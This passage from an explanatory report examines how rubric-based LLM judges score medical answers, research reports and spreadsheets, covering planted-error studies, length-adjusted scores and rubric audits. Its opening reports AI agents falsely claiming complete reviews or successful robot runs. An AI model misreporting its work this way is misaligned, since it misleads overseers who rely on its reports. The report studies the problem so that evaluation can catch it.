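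The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. Many of these reports would still meet a criterion such as "describes the scope of the review", and a judge could discover the false claim only by comparing the report with the trajectory.

False reports also occur in physical tasks. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control a robot, three recent agents claimed success on 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed attempts. Some rubrics now penalize this directly. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing the claims of machine-learning papers, gives a failed run a few points if the agent reports the failure and the records show that the code ran. If the agent misrepresents what it did, the run gets zero and is disqualified.

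## Experiments that plant errors in graded answers

Agreement studies can't show what a rubric leaves out, because the judge and the experts use the same criteria. To test the rubric and the judge together, researchers insert one known error into a graded answer and grade it again with the same rubric and judge. If the grading is sensitive to the error, the score falls.

The false claim about the depot's power supply would be such an error. No criterion covers it, so the bus report keeps its 68%. A single pair of reports proves little, but hundreds can show how often a serious error lowers an answer's score. The method predates the current benchmarks. In *Finding blind spots in evaluator LLMs with interpretable checklists* (2024), Doddapaneni and colleagues planted flaws in good answers. According to Farrow and colleagues, the model judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time.

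Each pair has three possible outcomes. The original *wins* if it scores higher than the edited version, *ties* if the scores are equal, and *loses* if it scores lower. Farrow and colleagues combine the outcomes in a *paired measure* (their name for it is paired AUROC):

paired measure = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ number of pairs

A value of 1 means the original always scores higher, and 0.5 is chance. Three wins, six ties and one loss give (3 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.6. A value of 0.5 can mean that errors never change the score, or that they raise it as often as they lower it, so the win and loss rates matter too. *Super Research* (2026) defines a stricter measure for research reports, the responsiveness rate. This is the share of reports whose score moves in the right direction, by more than a set margin, after someone removes or adds facts. A tie counts as a failure, so the same ten pairs would get 30%.

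### How the Oxford study planted its errors

Farrow and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran an especially thorough version of the experiment in September 2026. They started with 13 types of medical error that earlier research had found in language models' answers, and revised the list with clinicians. Some types are factual mistakes, such as a wrong dose or threshold (for example, the blood pressure at which to start treatment). Others concern urgency. *Under-triage* means telling a patient to wait when they need care, and *over-triage* means sending them to hospital for something minor. The list also includes invented evidence, omitted steps and overconfidence.

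OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two other models independently decided which types of error could fit each answer, and a type was eligible only if both agreed. A dosage error, for instance, fits only an answer that mentions a dose. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then edited the answer to introduce the error, with instructions to leave the rest unchanged.

The editing model never saw the rubric, so it could not target specific criteria. In an earlier study that Farrow and colleagues describe, researchers instructed a model to contradict the rubric, which guarantees that some criterion covers the error. An error introduced without seeing the rubric is more like a real mistake, which may or may not fall under any of the criteria.

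Every edit had to pass two checks. First, a program rejected edits that changed too much. For example, a dosage error could replace no more than six tokens. A model judge then checked that the answer contained exactly one new error of the intended type, that the error could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read fluently. If an edit failed, the editing model got one more attempt.

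Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then looked at 117 of the HealthBench pairs, two reviewers to a pair, with the edit highlighted. They judged whether the edit could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and in 80.3% of the 234 reviews they said it could. In one pair, the edit replaced paracetamol or ibuprofen with aspirin for a child's ear infection, and both reviewers saw the danger.

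The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error that do not directly contradict the original advice, such as invented evidence. One edit attached a made-up registry study to a figure that was already correct. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's management, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to have the operation. But every reviewer who saw a dosage error, a threshold error or a case of under-triage said it could change management.

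### Most planted errors left the score unchanged

Farrow and colleagues graded the pairs with the benchmarks' own rubrics and recommended judges, which were GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and LiveMedBench and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional. LiveMedBench consists of clinical cases collected online.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original wins | Tie | Original loses | Paired measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
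| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

A tie was the most common result on all three. HealthBench Professional was barely above chance, probably in part because its rubrics average about two criteria, so they are less likely to cover the fact that the edit changed.

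The version with the planted error sometimes scored higher than the original, probably because the judge marked inconsistently. Two versions normally tie only if the judge marks every criterion the same way both times, so one inconsistent mark can break the tie in either direction. When Farrow and colleagues regraded the HealthBench pairs on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of them.

Random grading errors should raise the score of an answer with a planted error about as often as they lower it, so the gap between the two rates is a better measure of detection than the rate of lower scores alone. The gap is about 20 percentage points on HealthBench, 9 on LiveMedBench and 3 on HealthBench Professional. As a rough estimate, about one in five planted errors lowered a HealthBench score for a reason other than chance.

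The choice of editing model hardly mattered, as two other editing models gave paired measures of 0.608 and 0.611 on HealthBench. The choice of judge mattered somewhat more. On one set of 2,039 pairs, the measure was 0.608 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better than GPT-4.1 at penalizing an unsupported extra diagnosis (0.780 against 0.512), but all three judges scored between 0.53 and 0.55 on wrong thresholds.

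The result also depended on which model wrote the answers. When the same model made the edits, the paired measure was 0.664 for answers by OpenBioLLM-70B, a weak medical model, and 0.608 for answers by o3. The o3 answers were more than twice as long, and errors in longer answers lowered the score less often. Length accounted for roughly 35% to 43% of the gap between the answer models, and the rest is unexplained. If the pattern holds more widely, rubrics are least sensitive to single errors in the kind of answers strong models write.

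### Why doses slip through and missed emergencies do not

On HealthBench, the original answer won a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 types. The table shows these three and five others. To explain the differences, Farrow and colleagues had three language models decide by majority vote whether any question-specific criterion dealt with the content the edit changed. The last column gives the share of cases in which no criterion did.

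| Planted error | Original wins | Tie | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 72.8% | 23.6% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 38.7% | 47% |
| Over-triage | 46.6% | 41.8% | 47% |
| Omitted step | 33.6% | 55.8% | 35% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 88% |

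A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that urgency will matter, and will probably include a criterion such as "tells the user to seek emergency care". An under-triage edit makes that criterion fail. To catch a wrong dose, the physician would have to predict which drugs an answer might mention and list the right dose for each. Wrong thresholds are even harder to catch, because one answer can contain several and a rubric rarely lists any. Invented evidence adds a sentence without changing the others, so all the presence criteria are still met.

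About 70% of the errors that the reviewers unanimously thought could change a patient's care, such as wrong doses and thresholds, had no effect on the score. Harmless edits therefore can't explain the ties.

Gaps in coverage explain only some of the missed errors. A relevant criterion existed for about two thirds of the omitted steps, but the score fell in only one third of those pairs. The remaining text may still have met the criterion, or the judge may have accepted partial evidence, a common mistake in RuVerBench. The definition of "relevant" was also loose. For a dosage error, the criterion only had to concern the drug, so "recommends paracetamol" would count even though an answer with the wrong dose still meets it.

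HealthBench's general criteria, which many questions share, penalized wrong treatments about as well as the question-specific criteria did, and over-triage at least as well. They did no better than chance on wrong doses and thresholds. A judge can apparently notice from general knowledge that a treatment is wrong for a condition, but it passes a plausible number unless the rubric specifies the number to look for.

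HealthBench questions with longer rubrics had fewer ties, but the paired measure did not rise with the number of criteria. Among pairs whose scores differed, the original answer scored higher in 87.8% when the rubric had roughly 2 to 6 criteria and in 67.8% when it had 16 or more. Many of the extra criteria were unrelated to the error and gave the judge more chances to grade the two answers inconsistently.

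### What happened without the fact-checking criteria

In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues kept the errors fixed and varied the rubric. They used MedHallu, a collection of medical questions that each have a correct answer and a convincing false one. The questions come from the titles of research papers and the correct answers from the abstracts. Many correct answers contain phrases such as "our findings", which would reveal that they are the correct ones, so the researchers kept only the 490 pairs whose correct answer made sense by itself.

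The three rubrics ranged from general to specific. For the first, the researchers wrote a fixed list of 12 criteria, such as "medically accurate", for all the questions. OpenRubrics, a small model trained to write rubrics, produced about eight fairly general criteria per question. RubricHub's method produced about 29, most of which named particular facts. The table gives the paired measure for each combination.

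| Judge | Fixed list | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.626 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.826 |

GPT-4.1 did almost as well with the fixed list as with RubricHub's 29 criteria, because it could judge "medically accurate" from its own knowledge. That knowledge was not enough for the 195 pairs whose false answers were hardest to spot, where it reached 0.641 with the fixed list and 0.792 with RubricHub. Qwen3-14B reached only 0.397 on these pairs with the fixed list, meaning it scored the false answer higher more often than the correct one.

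Farrow and colleagues then removed the criteria checkable in a reference book, about 79% of the RubricHub list. On the hard pairs, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the paired measure fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The remaining criteria, on matters such as tone, structure and topic coverage, were usually met by both answers or by neither, so much of the list's ability to separate the answers had come from the factual criteria.

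MedHallu is an unusually easy test for a specific rubric. RubricHub's method could see most of the abstract that the correct answer came from, so its criteria often came close to stating that answer. A simple program that checked whether each answer agreed with the abstract did about as well on the hard pairs. A physician writing a HealthBench rubric can't see in advance which facts will matter, which probably explains part of the gap between 0.826 on MedHallu and 0.599 on HealthBench. MedHallu's false answers also get the main point wrong, while the edited HealthBench answers get one detail wrong.

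### Criteria that name the type of error

If rubrics miss errors because no criterion mentions them, an obvious remedy is to add criteria for common error types. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 descriptions into a criterion worth −7 points, the average for negative criteria in their HealthBench sample. GPT-4.1 then used this list to grade the original and edited answers.

Detection rates varied widely by type of error. The matching criterion caught 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of the over-triage and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but only 30.8% of the wrong doses, 16.7% of the wrong thresholds and 2.2% of the omitted steps. The criterion for wrong doses told the judge to look for them but did not give the correct dose.

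At first, false alarms on the original answers looked rare for twelve of the criteria, which each flagged fewer than 2% of the 500 originals. The remaining criterion, failing to ask for information, flagged about 45% and was useless for telling the originals from the answers with planted errors.

The 90.6% for invented evidence was misleading, however. The judge's explanations suggested that it was guessing based on whether a study sounded familiar. Farrow and colleagues therefore took 30 edited answers and replaced the invented studies with real ones published after 2024, which they had verified by hand. GPT-4.1 called 29 of the 30 fabricated, in some cases because it treated 2026 as a future date. When they repeated the test with ten older real studies, GPT-4.1 rejected eight.

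In total, the judge flagged 37 of 40 real studies (92.5%), which is no lower than its rate for invented ones. In these answers, the criterion detected added citations, whether the studies were real or invented. The low rate on the originals may mean that o3 seldom cited studies in that style.

More than half of the answers with over-triage, a wrong treatment or a missed contraindication also triggered at least one criterion meant for another type of error. This does little harm to the total score, because the answer still loses points, but it makes the marks on individual criteria a poor guide to what went wrong.

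### Checking each claim by search

Farrow and colleagues also tried giving the judge outside evidence, using a simplified version of SAFE, a fact-checking method from Google DeepMind. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, about 32 on average, turned each claim into a Google search and decided whether the results supported it. The test covered 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied under the ordinary rubric. It excluded omissions because a missing sentence contains no claim to check.

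The checker picked out the planted error as a separate claim in 88.7% of the pairs and judged 87.5% of those claims to be unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed. It flagged every piece of invented evidence and 94% of the wrong doses that it had picked out. Both kinds of error are very hard to cover with criteria written in advance.

But the same check flagged the original text in 55.3% of cases. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of these flags may have exposed real mistakes by o3. Even so, a check that flags more than half of ordinary passages can't be used to penalize answers without further work. The gap between the two versions varied by type of error. For wrong doses, the checker flagged 94% of the isolated errors and 56% of the originals. For under-triage, the figures were 74% and 62%, perhaps because a dose is easier to verify by searching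 than how urgently a particular patient needs care.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a current one with better sources might raise fewer false alarms. The researchers also wanted to try MedScore, a medical fact-checker, but it split each answer into about 170 claims, and verifying them all would have exceeded the remaining budget.

For now, the two remedies suit different errors. A criterion that names the type of error works when a judge can recognize the error from the answer and its own knowledge, as with needless alarm. Search is more promising for errors in names, numbers and citations, as long as a person or a stronger checker reviews what it flags.

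### Reversed, padded and shortened answers

The Oxford study changed one detail at a time, while Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness* (2026), damaged growing shares of an answer and measured how fast the score fell. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random or added irrelevant ones, using HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions.

Reversing sentences clearly lowered scores, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If these slopes give the change in score, on a 0-to-1 scale, per share of sentences reversed, then reversing one sentence in twenty lowers a HealthBench answer's score by about 2 points out of 100. Such a small drop is compatible with the many ties in the Oxford study. A single wrong sentence usually isn't covered by any criterion, but when much of an answer is wrong, some of the errors are bound to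 be.

Irrelevant additions had much less effect. *RubricRobustness* reports that lowering the score by 25% often required changing more than 35% of the sentences. A padded answer still meets criteria that check whether something is present, although the reader has to search for what they need.

A test on research reports supports the same conclusion. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which derives rubrics from experts' reports, added 40% irrelevant text to 30 reports by three agents. Compared with grading the same report twice, the score changed by +1.1 points with one judge and +0.8 with another, neither distinguishable from zero. Duplicating paragraphs also made no detectable difference. With only 30 reports, the test could rule out effects of more than about 3 points but not a small increase from padding.

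Deleting content lowered scores sharply in the same experiment. When the researchers removed every passage that answered one question, the score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores for questions that had lost no text barely changed, so the judges were responding to the missing analysis and not just to a shorter report. Still, the score did not fall for 7 of the 27 questions with one judge and 5 with the other.

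This is much higher than the 33.6% of omitted steps that lowered a HealthBench score, but the two tests measured different things. The RubricAtlas deletions removed material that the rubric was known to cover. The Oxford edits removed a step that a model had rated as clinically important, whether or not any criterion mentioned it. Judges seem fairly good at noticing when content listed in a rubric is missing, but rubrics are less reliable at listing the content that matters.

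Flawed reasoning is harder to catch than missing text because the report still looks complete. *DREAM* (2026) added circular arguments and unsupported claims to research reports while keeping them fluent and well structured. Scores on RACE, an existing quality measure for such reports, fell by only about 9% on average, and several flawed reports scored higher than the sound versions. Scores on DREAM's own measure of reasoning quality fell by about 40%. That drop may be different for other kinds of flaws, since DREAM's developers designed both the flaws and the measure, but this does not affect the RACE result.

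### How planted errors differ from real ones

Changes meant to introduce errors do not always do so. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inserted mistakes into scientific papers, from flipped signs in equations to misread experimental results, to see how many of them AI reviewers would find. When the researchers checked a sample of 40 by hand, 33 were valid errors, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. Even a perfect reviewer would therefore appear to miss some errors. The same may be true of the Oxford study, in which clinicians saw no effect on diagnosis or management in a fifth of their reviews.

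The mix of errors is artificial as well. Invented evidence made up 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs because a fake study fits into almost any answer, while only six pairs involved a failure to ask for information. HealthBench will catch more of a model's real mistakes than the overall 0.599 suggests if they are mostly wrong treatments, and fewer if they are mostly wrong doses.

Real mistakes also tend to come in groups. A model that misreads a case may get the diagnosis, treatment and urgency all wrong and so fail several criteria, while each Oxford edit changed one thing and left the rest of the answer sound. The study could also understate what rubrics miss, because a model judge had to recognize each planted error before it was included, which excluded mistakes too subtle for that judge.

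Most of this evidence comes from medical answers a few hundred words long, and the rest from research reports. An agent's files can contain kinds of errors that prose can't. A wrong input in a spreadsheet spreads to every formula that depends on it, and a grader will probably catch it if a criterion states the correct total. But a sheet may meet the same criterion even if the agent has typed the correct total over a formula. An experiment on spreadsheets would have to plant both kinds of error.

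## Answer length in published scores

Irrelevant padding barely changes a rubric score, but relevant additions can raise it, because most criteria check whether an answer includes something. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) warns that long answers can raise scores on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional without making a model safer or more useful in practice. OpenAI therefore started to report length-adjusted scores. It prints the raw scores and average lengths beside them, so readers can see how much the adjustment changes the results.

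### The formula

The correction is a straight line:

adjusted score = raw score − *k* × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

The raw score is the ordinary rubric score on a scale of 0 to 100, the length is the number of characters in the final answer, and *k* is a fixed penalty. An answer of 2,000 characters, or a little over 300 words, keeps its raw score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. The penalty depends on the set of questions:

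| Question set | Penalty *k* per 500 characters |
|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (a difficult subset) | 3.92 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 |

GPT-5.1's answers on HealthBench averaged 4,222 characters, 2,222 over the reference length. Its penalty is 2.99 × 2,222 ÷ 500, or 13.3 points, which lowers its score from 64.2 to 50.9. GPT-5's answers averaged 904 characters over, and it lost 5.4 points. The table shows all five models in the system card, ordered by length.

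| Model | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |

The models rank in the same order by answer length and by raw score. After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last. On the Hard set, it is almost level with the leader before the adjustment (41.4 against 41.6) and last after it (25.4). Five models are too few to prove much, and they differ in more than length. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.1 again wrote the longest answers but had the lowest raw score.

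### Where the penalties come from

To measure how answer length affects scores, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings, which change how much a model writes. Comparing different models wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because the model with longer answers may also have more medical knowledge. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 50 when its answers average 2,000 characters and 56 when they average 3,000. Its medical knowledge is the same in both runs, so the 6-point gain comes from the extra 1,000 characters, which is 3 points per 500 characters.

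This method measures how many extra points longer answers get, but not how many of those points they deserve. At a low verbosity setting, the model may leave out a useful warning along with the padding. The length penalty then includes points that the warning deserved.

Length barely affects scores on the Consensus set, probably because the five models have little left to gain. Their raw scores are between 94.7 and 96.4, so a perfect answer would add at most about 5 points. The set uses only general criteria that physicians agreed on, and a short answer can meet those. GPT-5.1 loses less than one point there despite averaging 4,171 characters. On the Hard set, raw scores range from 30 to 42, so a longer answer could still gain most of the points.

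HealthBench Professional doesn't fit this pattern. Its raw scores are around 50, yet its penalty is only half of HealthBench's. Its rubrics are very short and may list mainly essentials, which a model either knows or doesn't. HealthBench's longer rubrics can include more details that an extra paragraph might happen to supply.

### Rankings before and after

Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported both raw and length-adjusted scores, using OpenAI's method. Opus 5 had the highest raw HealthBench score of any Claude model, 4.6 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Adjusting for length lowered its score by about twice that margin. The table compares Opus 5's results with those in OpenAI's September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

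| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, raw | 67.1 | 56.9 |
| HealthBench, adjusted | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Professional, raw | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted | 59.8 | 64.7 |

Opus 5 leads on both benchmarks before the length adjustment but trails on both afterward. The size of the deductions implies that its answers averaged about 3,600 characters on HealthBench and 6,600 on Professional, about twice GPT-6 Astra's averages of 1,760 and 3,185.

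The reversal on Professional is more convincing than the one on HealthBench. On HealthBench, Opus 5 falls behind only if the penalty is above about 2.8 points per 500 characters, just below OpenAI's estimate of 2.99. On Professional, it falls behind at any penalty above about 0.76, so the reversal would hold even if the official penalty of 1.47 were cut by almost half.

Anthropic also used a different judge, Claude Opus 4.8, whereas OpenAI's benchmarks come with OpenAI models as judges. If Opus 4.8 favoured a model from its own family, Opus 5's scores are too high both before and after the adjustment. That could easily matter on HealthBench, where the gap is only half a point.

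*InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical benchmarks compiled by a collaboration of the same name, tested both companies' models with the same procedure. It used length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional and ran each question eight times. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5, a later model than Opus 5, in every medical specialty and every category of expertise. This matches the adjusted order in the table, but without the corresponding raw scores, readers can't tell how much of Astra's lead is due to shorter answers.

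The correction also affects how much progress HealthBench seems to show. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the raw score fell from 63.1 to 56.9, while the adjusted score barely changed, going from 57.7 to 58.3. On HealthBench Professional, both scores rose, the raw score from 51.0 to 68.2 and the adjusted score from 46.2 to 64.7, so the improvement there doesn't depend on the correction.

OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, beyond which differences between strong models mostly reflect measurement noise. *InclusionMed* left HealthBench out of its index because the benchmark did not separate eight test models well enough. If both are right, differences in answer length may account for much of the remaining spread in the leading models' raw HealthBench scores.

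### Is the correction fair?

Extra length is often useful. A patient may need the additional warning, and OpenAI agrees that longer answers can be better when they add valuable information. Such additions still raise the adjusted score if they earn more points than the formula deducts for their length. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5's answers were about 500 characters longer than GPT-5.4's, and it led by 5.3 points before the adjustment and 3.7 points after.

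A typical HealthBench rubric has 11 criteria. If they all had equal positive weight, each would be worth about 9 points, enough to offset the length correction for about 1,500 characters. This rough calculation suggests that a model able to guess the criteria can still raise its corrected score by writing a paragraph on each likely one, although adding text that meets no criteria would lower it.

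Useful material that no criterion mentions is a harder case. A correct and important warning outside the rubric doesn't change the raw score, but it lowers the adjusted score. The adjustment therefore increases the influence of the rubric's gaps, because a model now loses points for telling the patient something that the physician who wrote the rubric didn't think of.

However, longer answers have drawbacks that rubrics seldom record. They contain more claims, any of which could be wrong. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each response. Length can also be a problem in itself. In some conversations about reducing the harm from risky behaviour, Anthropic found Opus 5's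 responses longer and more detailed than was desirable. A length penalty accounts for these drawbacks only crudely, but the raw score leaves most of them out.

#### One line for every model

OpenAI estimated the penalties from its own models, and Anthropic and *InclusionMed* apply them to other companies' models. The formula deducts too little for the effect of length on a model's score if that model gives more relevant advice in each extra paragraph than OpenAI's models do, and too much if it repeats itself more. Running the model at several verbosity settings would show how large its penalty should be.

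The relationship between length and score may also not be linear. An answer can meet each criterion only once, so the first 500 extra characters should usually earn more than the next 500. The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 are consistent with this. GPT-5.1 wrote 1,318 more characters per answer, a difference worth 7.9 points under the HealthBench penalty, but its raw score was only 1.1 points higher. GPT-5.1 may give weaker medical advice and have made up for it with length, as the adjusted ranking implies. Another possibility is that answers had already earned most of the points by 2,900 characters, in which case the formula subtracts points that GPT-5.1's extra length never added.

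It's still fairly safe to conclude that GPT-5.1's first place depended on length, because it loses its lead over GPT-5 at any penalty above 0.42 points per 500 characters, a seventh of the official figure. The conclusion that it was the worst of the five is less safe, because it falls to last place only if the penalty is at least 2.2 points.

#### The bonus for short answers

The length adjustment is linear and adds points below 2,000 characters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. Sol's adjusted HealthBench score was 3.6 points higher, 55.0 against 51.4. Its raw score was only 1.2 points higher, and the other 2.4 points came from cutting the average answer from 1,922 to 1,514 characters. Meeting slightly more criteria in fewer words is an improvement, but someone who saw only the adjusted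 scores might think the new model's advice had improved three times as much as the raw scores show.

The bonus can reverse the direction of a change in score. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the raw HealthBench score fell by 1.5 points, but the adjusted score rose by 1.8. Astra's answers earned a smaller share of the rubrics' points but were about 550 characters shorter.

The formula gives absurd results at the extremes. A blank reply that triggered no criterion would get 12 points on HealthBench and almost 16 on the Hard set, where GPT-5.3 Instant got an adjusted 20.2. A perfect answer of 1,000 characters would get 106 on HealthBench. *InclusionMed* allows such scores for single answers on HealthBench Professional and limits only the final average to the reporting range. No developer submits blank replies, but tuning a model to the adjusted score would reward dropping any sentence that is unlikely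 to meet a criterion. OpenAI notes that it doesn't describe the penalty to its models in their prompts. This keeps them from shortening answers during the test to suit the formula, although developers can still train models to give concise answers.

An adjustment that stopped at 2,000 characters would remove the bonus, but it would also treat 500-character and 2,000-character answers as equally long. Whether that is fairer depends on whether readers care about the difference in length.

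#### A symptom of the rubric

The correction only adds a character count and leaves the rubric, including its many presence criteria, unchanged. If the criteria don't catch a wrong dose, correcting for length won't either, since the right dose takes up about as much space.

Adding more absence criteria would address the cause, but controlling length during the test is simpler. Every model could answer under the same word limit, which would show how well it picks out what matters, though users don't normally set such a limit. Developers could instead run each model at several verbosity settings and compare scores at equal lengths, which would need no shared penalty. OpenAI has already run several of its models at different verbosity settings.

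Until then, the adjusted score is better for comparing models whose answers differ greatly in length, provided the raw score and the average length appear next to it. With all three, readers can try a different penalty and see whether the ranking holds.

### Reports and other deliverables

OpenAI's formula can't be applied unchanged to the longer work that agents produce. If the bus report ran to 50,000 characters, or about 20 pages, the HealthBench penalty would deduct 287 points, and even a flawless report would score far below zero. Research reports would need their own reference length and penalty, estimated from reports of different lengths on the same question. For a spreadsheet or a code repository, it isn't clear what to count, since the client may have asked for a large data table.

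*InclusionMed* adjusts HealthBench Professional scores for answer length, but not scores on its three agent benchmarks, in which agents work with patient records, carry out computational research or handle administrative cases. In two of these, PhysicianBench and CHI-Bench, an agent passes a case only if every check succeeds, so extra material can't make up for a failed check.

For a single commission, the planner could set a page limit. An ordinary rubric penalty for exceeding it would have to be larger than the 8 points that a section on winter range and a summary can add. Otherwise the longer report would still score at least as high, and the planner would have to reject any report over the limit.

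## Audits of rubrics and comparison with review of the whole work

A length correction changes the total score but not the criteria. Auditors can check the criteria themselves by looking for rubric items that are missing, unfair or impossible to mark. Experts can also review whole deliverables to see whether the high-scoring ones are those they would accept.

### Common defects

Aich and colleagues built RIFT, a catalogue of nine kinds of rubric defect, from experts' complaints about 85 rubrics, split into four batches. Three experts wrote free-form critiques of every rubric in the first batch. In later rounds, experts applied the draft catalogue, added complaints it did not cover and criticized the catalogue itself. The work ended when new rubrics revealed no new kinds of defect. *Are We Grading Properly?* applies RIFT to medical benchmarks. The table shows seven of the nine defects with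 invented examples from the bus rubric.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective | "Makes a convincing case", with no definition of convincing |
| Bundled | One item for both charging schemes and winter range |
| Ungrounded | "The ten-year cost is accurate", with no reference figure |
| Missing | The city asked for a timetable, but no item covers it |
| Easy to game | A point for every charging scheme the report names |
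| Low signal | Good and bad reports get nearly the same score |
| Redundant | Two items that both reward the same cost figure |

An auditor can find several of these problems by reading the rubric alongside the request. This is easier when the rubric is short. The Claw-Eval rubrics, which Ye and colleagues had people check for adequacy, average 7.2 items per task, while a PaperBench rubric can have nearly two thousand.

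RIFT counts a criterion as missing when the request implies a requirement that a grader could check. An audit using this definition would catch the forgotten timetable. It might not catch the false claim about the depot's power supply, because an auditor who reads only the request and the rubric has no particular reason to think of the power supply.

### Comparing several attempts

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *RubricCraft* that reading a rubric is not enough to validate it, because some defects appear only when attempts at the task differ. In their invented example, a user asks for a Total column on one sheet of a sales workbook, with the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric's three criteria are that the column exists, that each total equals the sum of its row, and that no other sheet has changed.

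One agent writes a formula in every row. Another computes the same numbers and pastes them in as fixed values. Both meet all three criteria and get the same score, but if the user later corrects a monthly figure, only the first agent's totals will update. A third agent writes the formulas and also restyles a header on another sheet. Its score depends on the judge, because the rubric does not define what counts as a change.

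RubricCraft automates this comparison. Agents, preferably built on models from different families, attempt the task, and a model judge marks every attempt on every criterion and cites its evidence. Another model then looks for four kinds of defect. A criterion is unfair if attempts that do what the user wanted still fail it. A rubric is incomplete if attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers, as with the formulas and the pasted values. A criterion does not discriminate if every attempt gets the same mark, although it may still be worth keeping, for example as a safety rule that all the agents happened to obey. A criterion is uncheckable if the judge cannot base its mark on evidence. To find uncheckable criteria, RubricCraft has the judge repeat the grading and looks for marks that change. It then rewrites the faulty criteria and tests the new version.

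For the bus report, this comparison might expose the false claim about the depot. If one report says the existing supply can charge the whole fleet and another says it can charge a tenth of it, the planner has a reason to look up the answer and add a criterion. The comparison won't expose the mistake if every agent makes it.

### What happened on real spreadsheets

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested their rubrics on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, a set of business spreadsheet problems. In the median task, an agent has to get 142 cells right and leave 6,374 others unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each attempted every task.

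The study compared three ways of grading the same workbooks. The first was the benchmark's own program, which requires every target cell to match a reference workbook and almost all other cells to stay the same. The second used a plain rubric that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote after seeing only the task and the original workbook. The third used the RubricCraft rubric. GPT-5.6 Sol applied both rubrics and could open the workbooks.

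| Outcome | Program | Plain rubric | RubricCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a workbook with under 80% of target cells right | 0% | 42.6% | 29.5% |
| Fails a workbook with at least 95% of target cells right | 42.6% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Ties or misorders two workbooks at least 5 points apart in accuracy | 84.9% | 53.9% | 34.1% |

The program's 0% is true by definition, because the study measures accuracy with the program's own cell comparison. The RubricCraft rubrics did better than the plain ones on all three measures but still passed more than a quarter of the clearly wrong workbooks.

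On 242 of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 85% with the RubricCraft rubrics, although only 61 of its workbooks passed the program's check and 105 had fewer than 80% of the target cells right. Workbooks that passed the check averaged 18 points more than those that failed, so the failing workbooks must have averaged about 80%, which many readers would take as a sign of good work.

Some of the workbooks that the program failed were probably fine. One task asked the agent to audit a model of a company buyout and replace typed-in numbers with formulas where appropriate. The agent replaced a typed rate of 5.3% with a link to the cell that calculates it. The value stayed the same, but the program counted the link as one of 46 unwanted changes that together caused the workbook to fail. The RubricCraft rubric explicitly allowed such links and gave full marks.

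However, the comparison with the plain rubric shows little about the effect of auditing. RubricCraft's rubric writer had more detailed instructions and could see how the reference workbook differed from the original. In the main experiment, the system also checked each rubric against only one attempt, so it could not learn from differences between attempts. Its first drafts did about as well as the final versions, passing 32.7% of Astra's wrong workbooks compared with 32.1%. The advantage therefore came from how the system wrote the rubrics, and the repairs added little or nothing.

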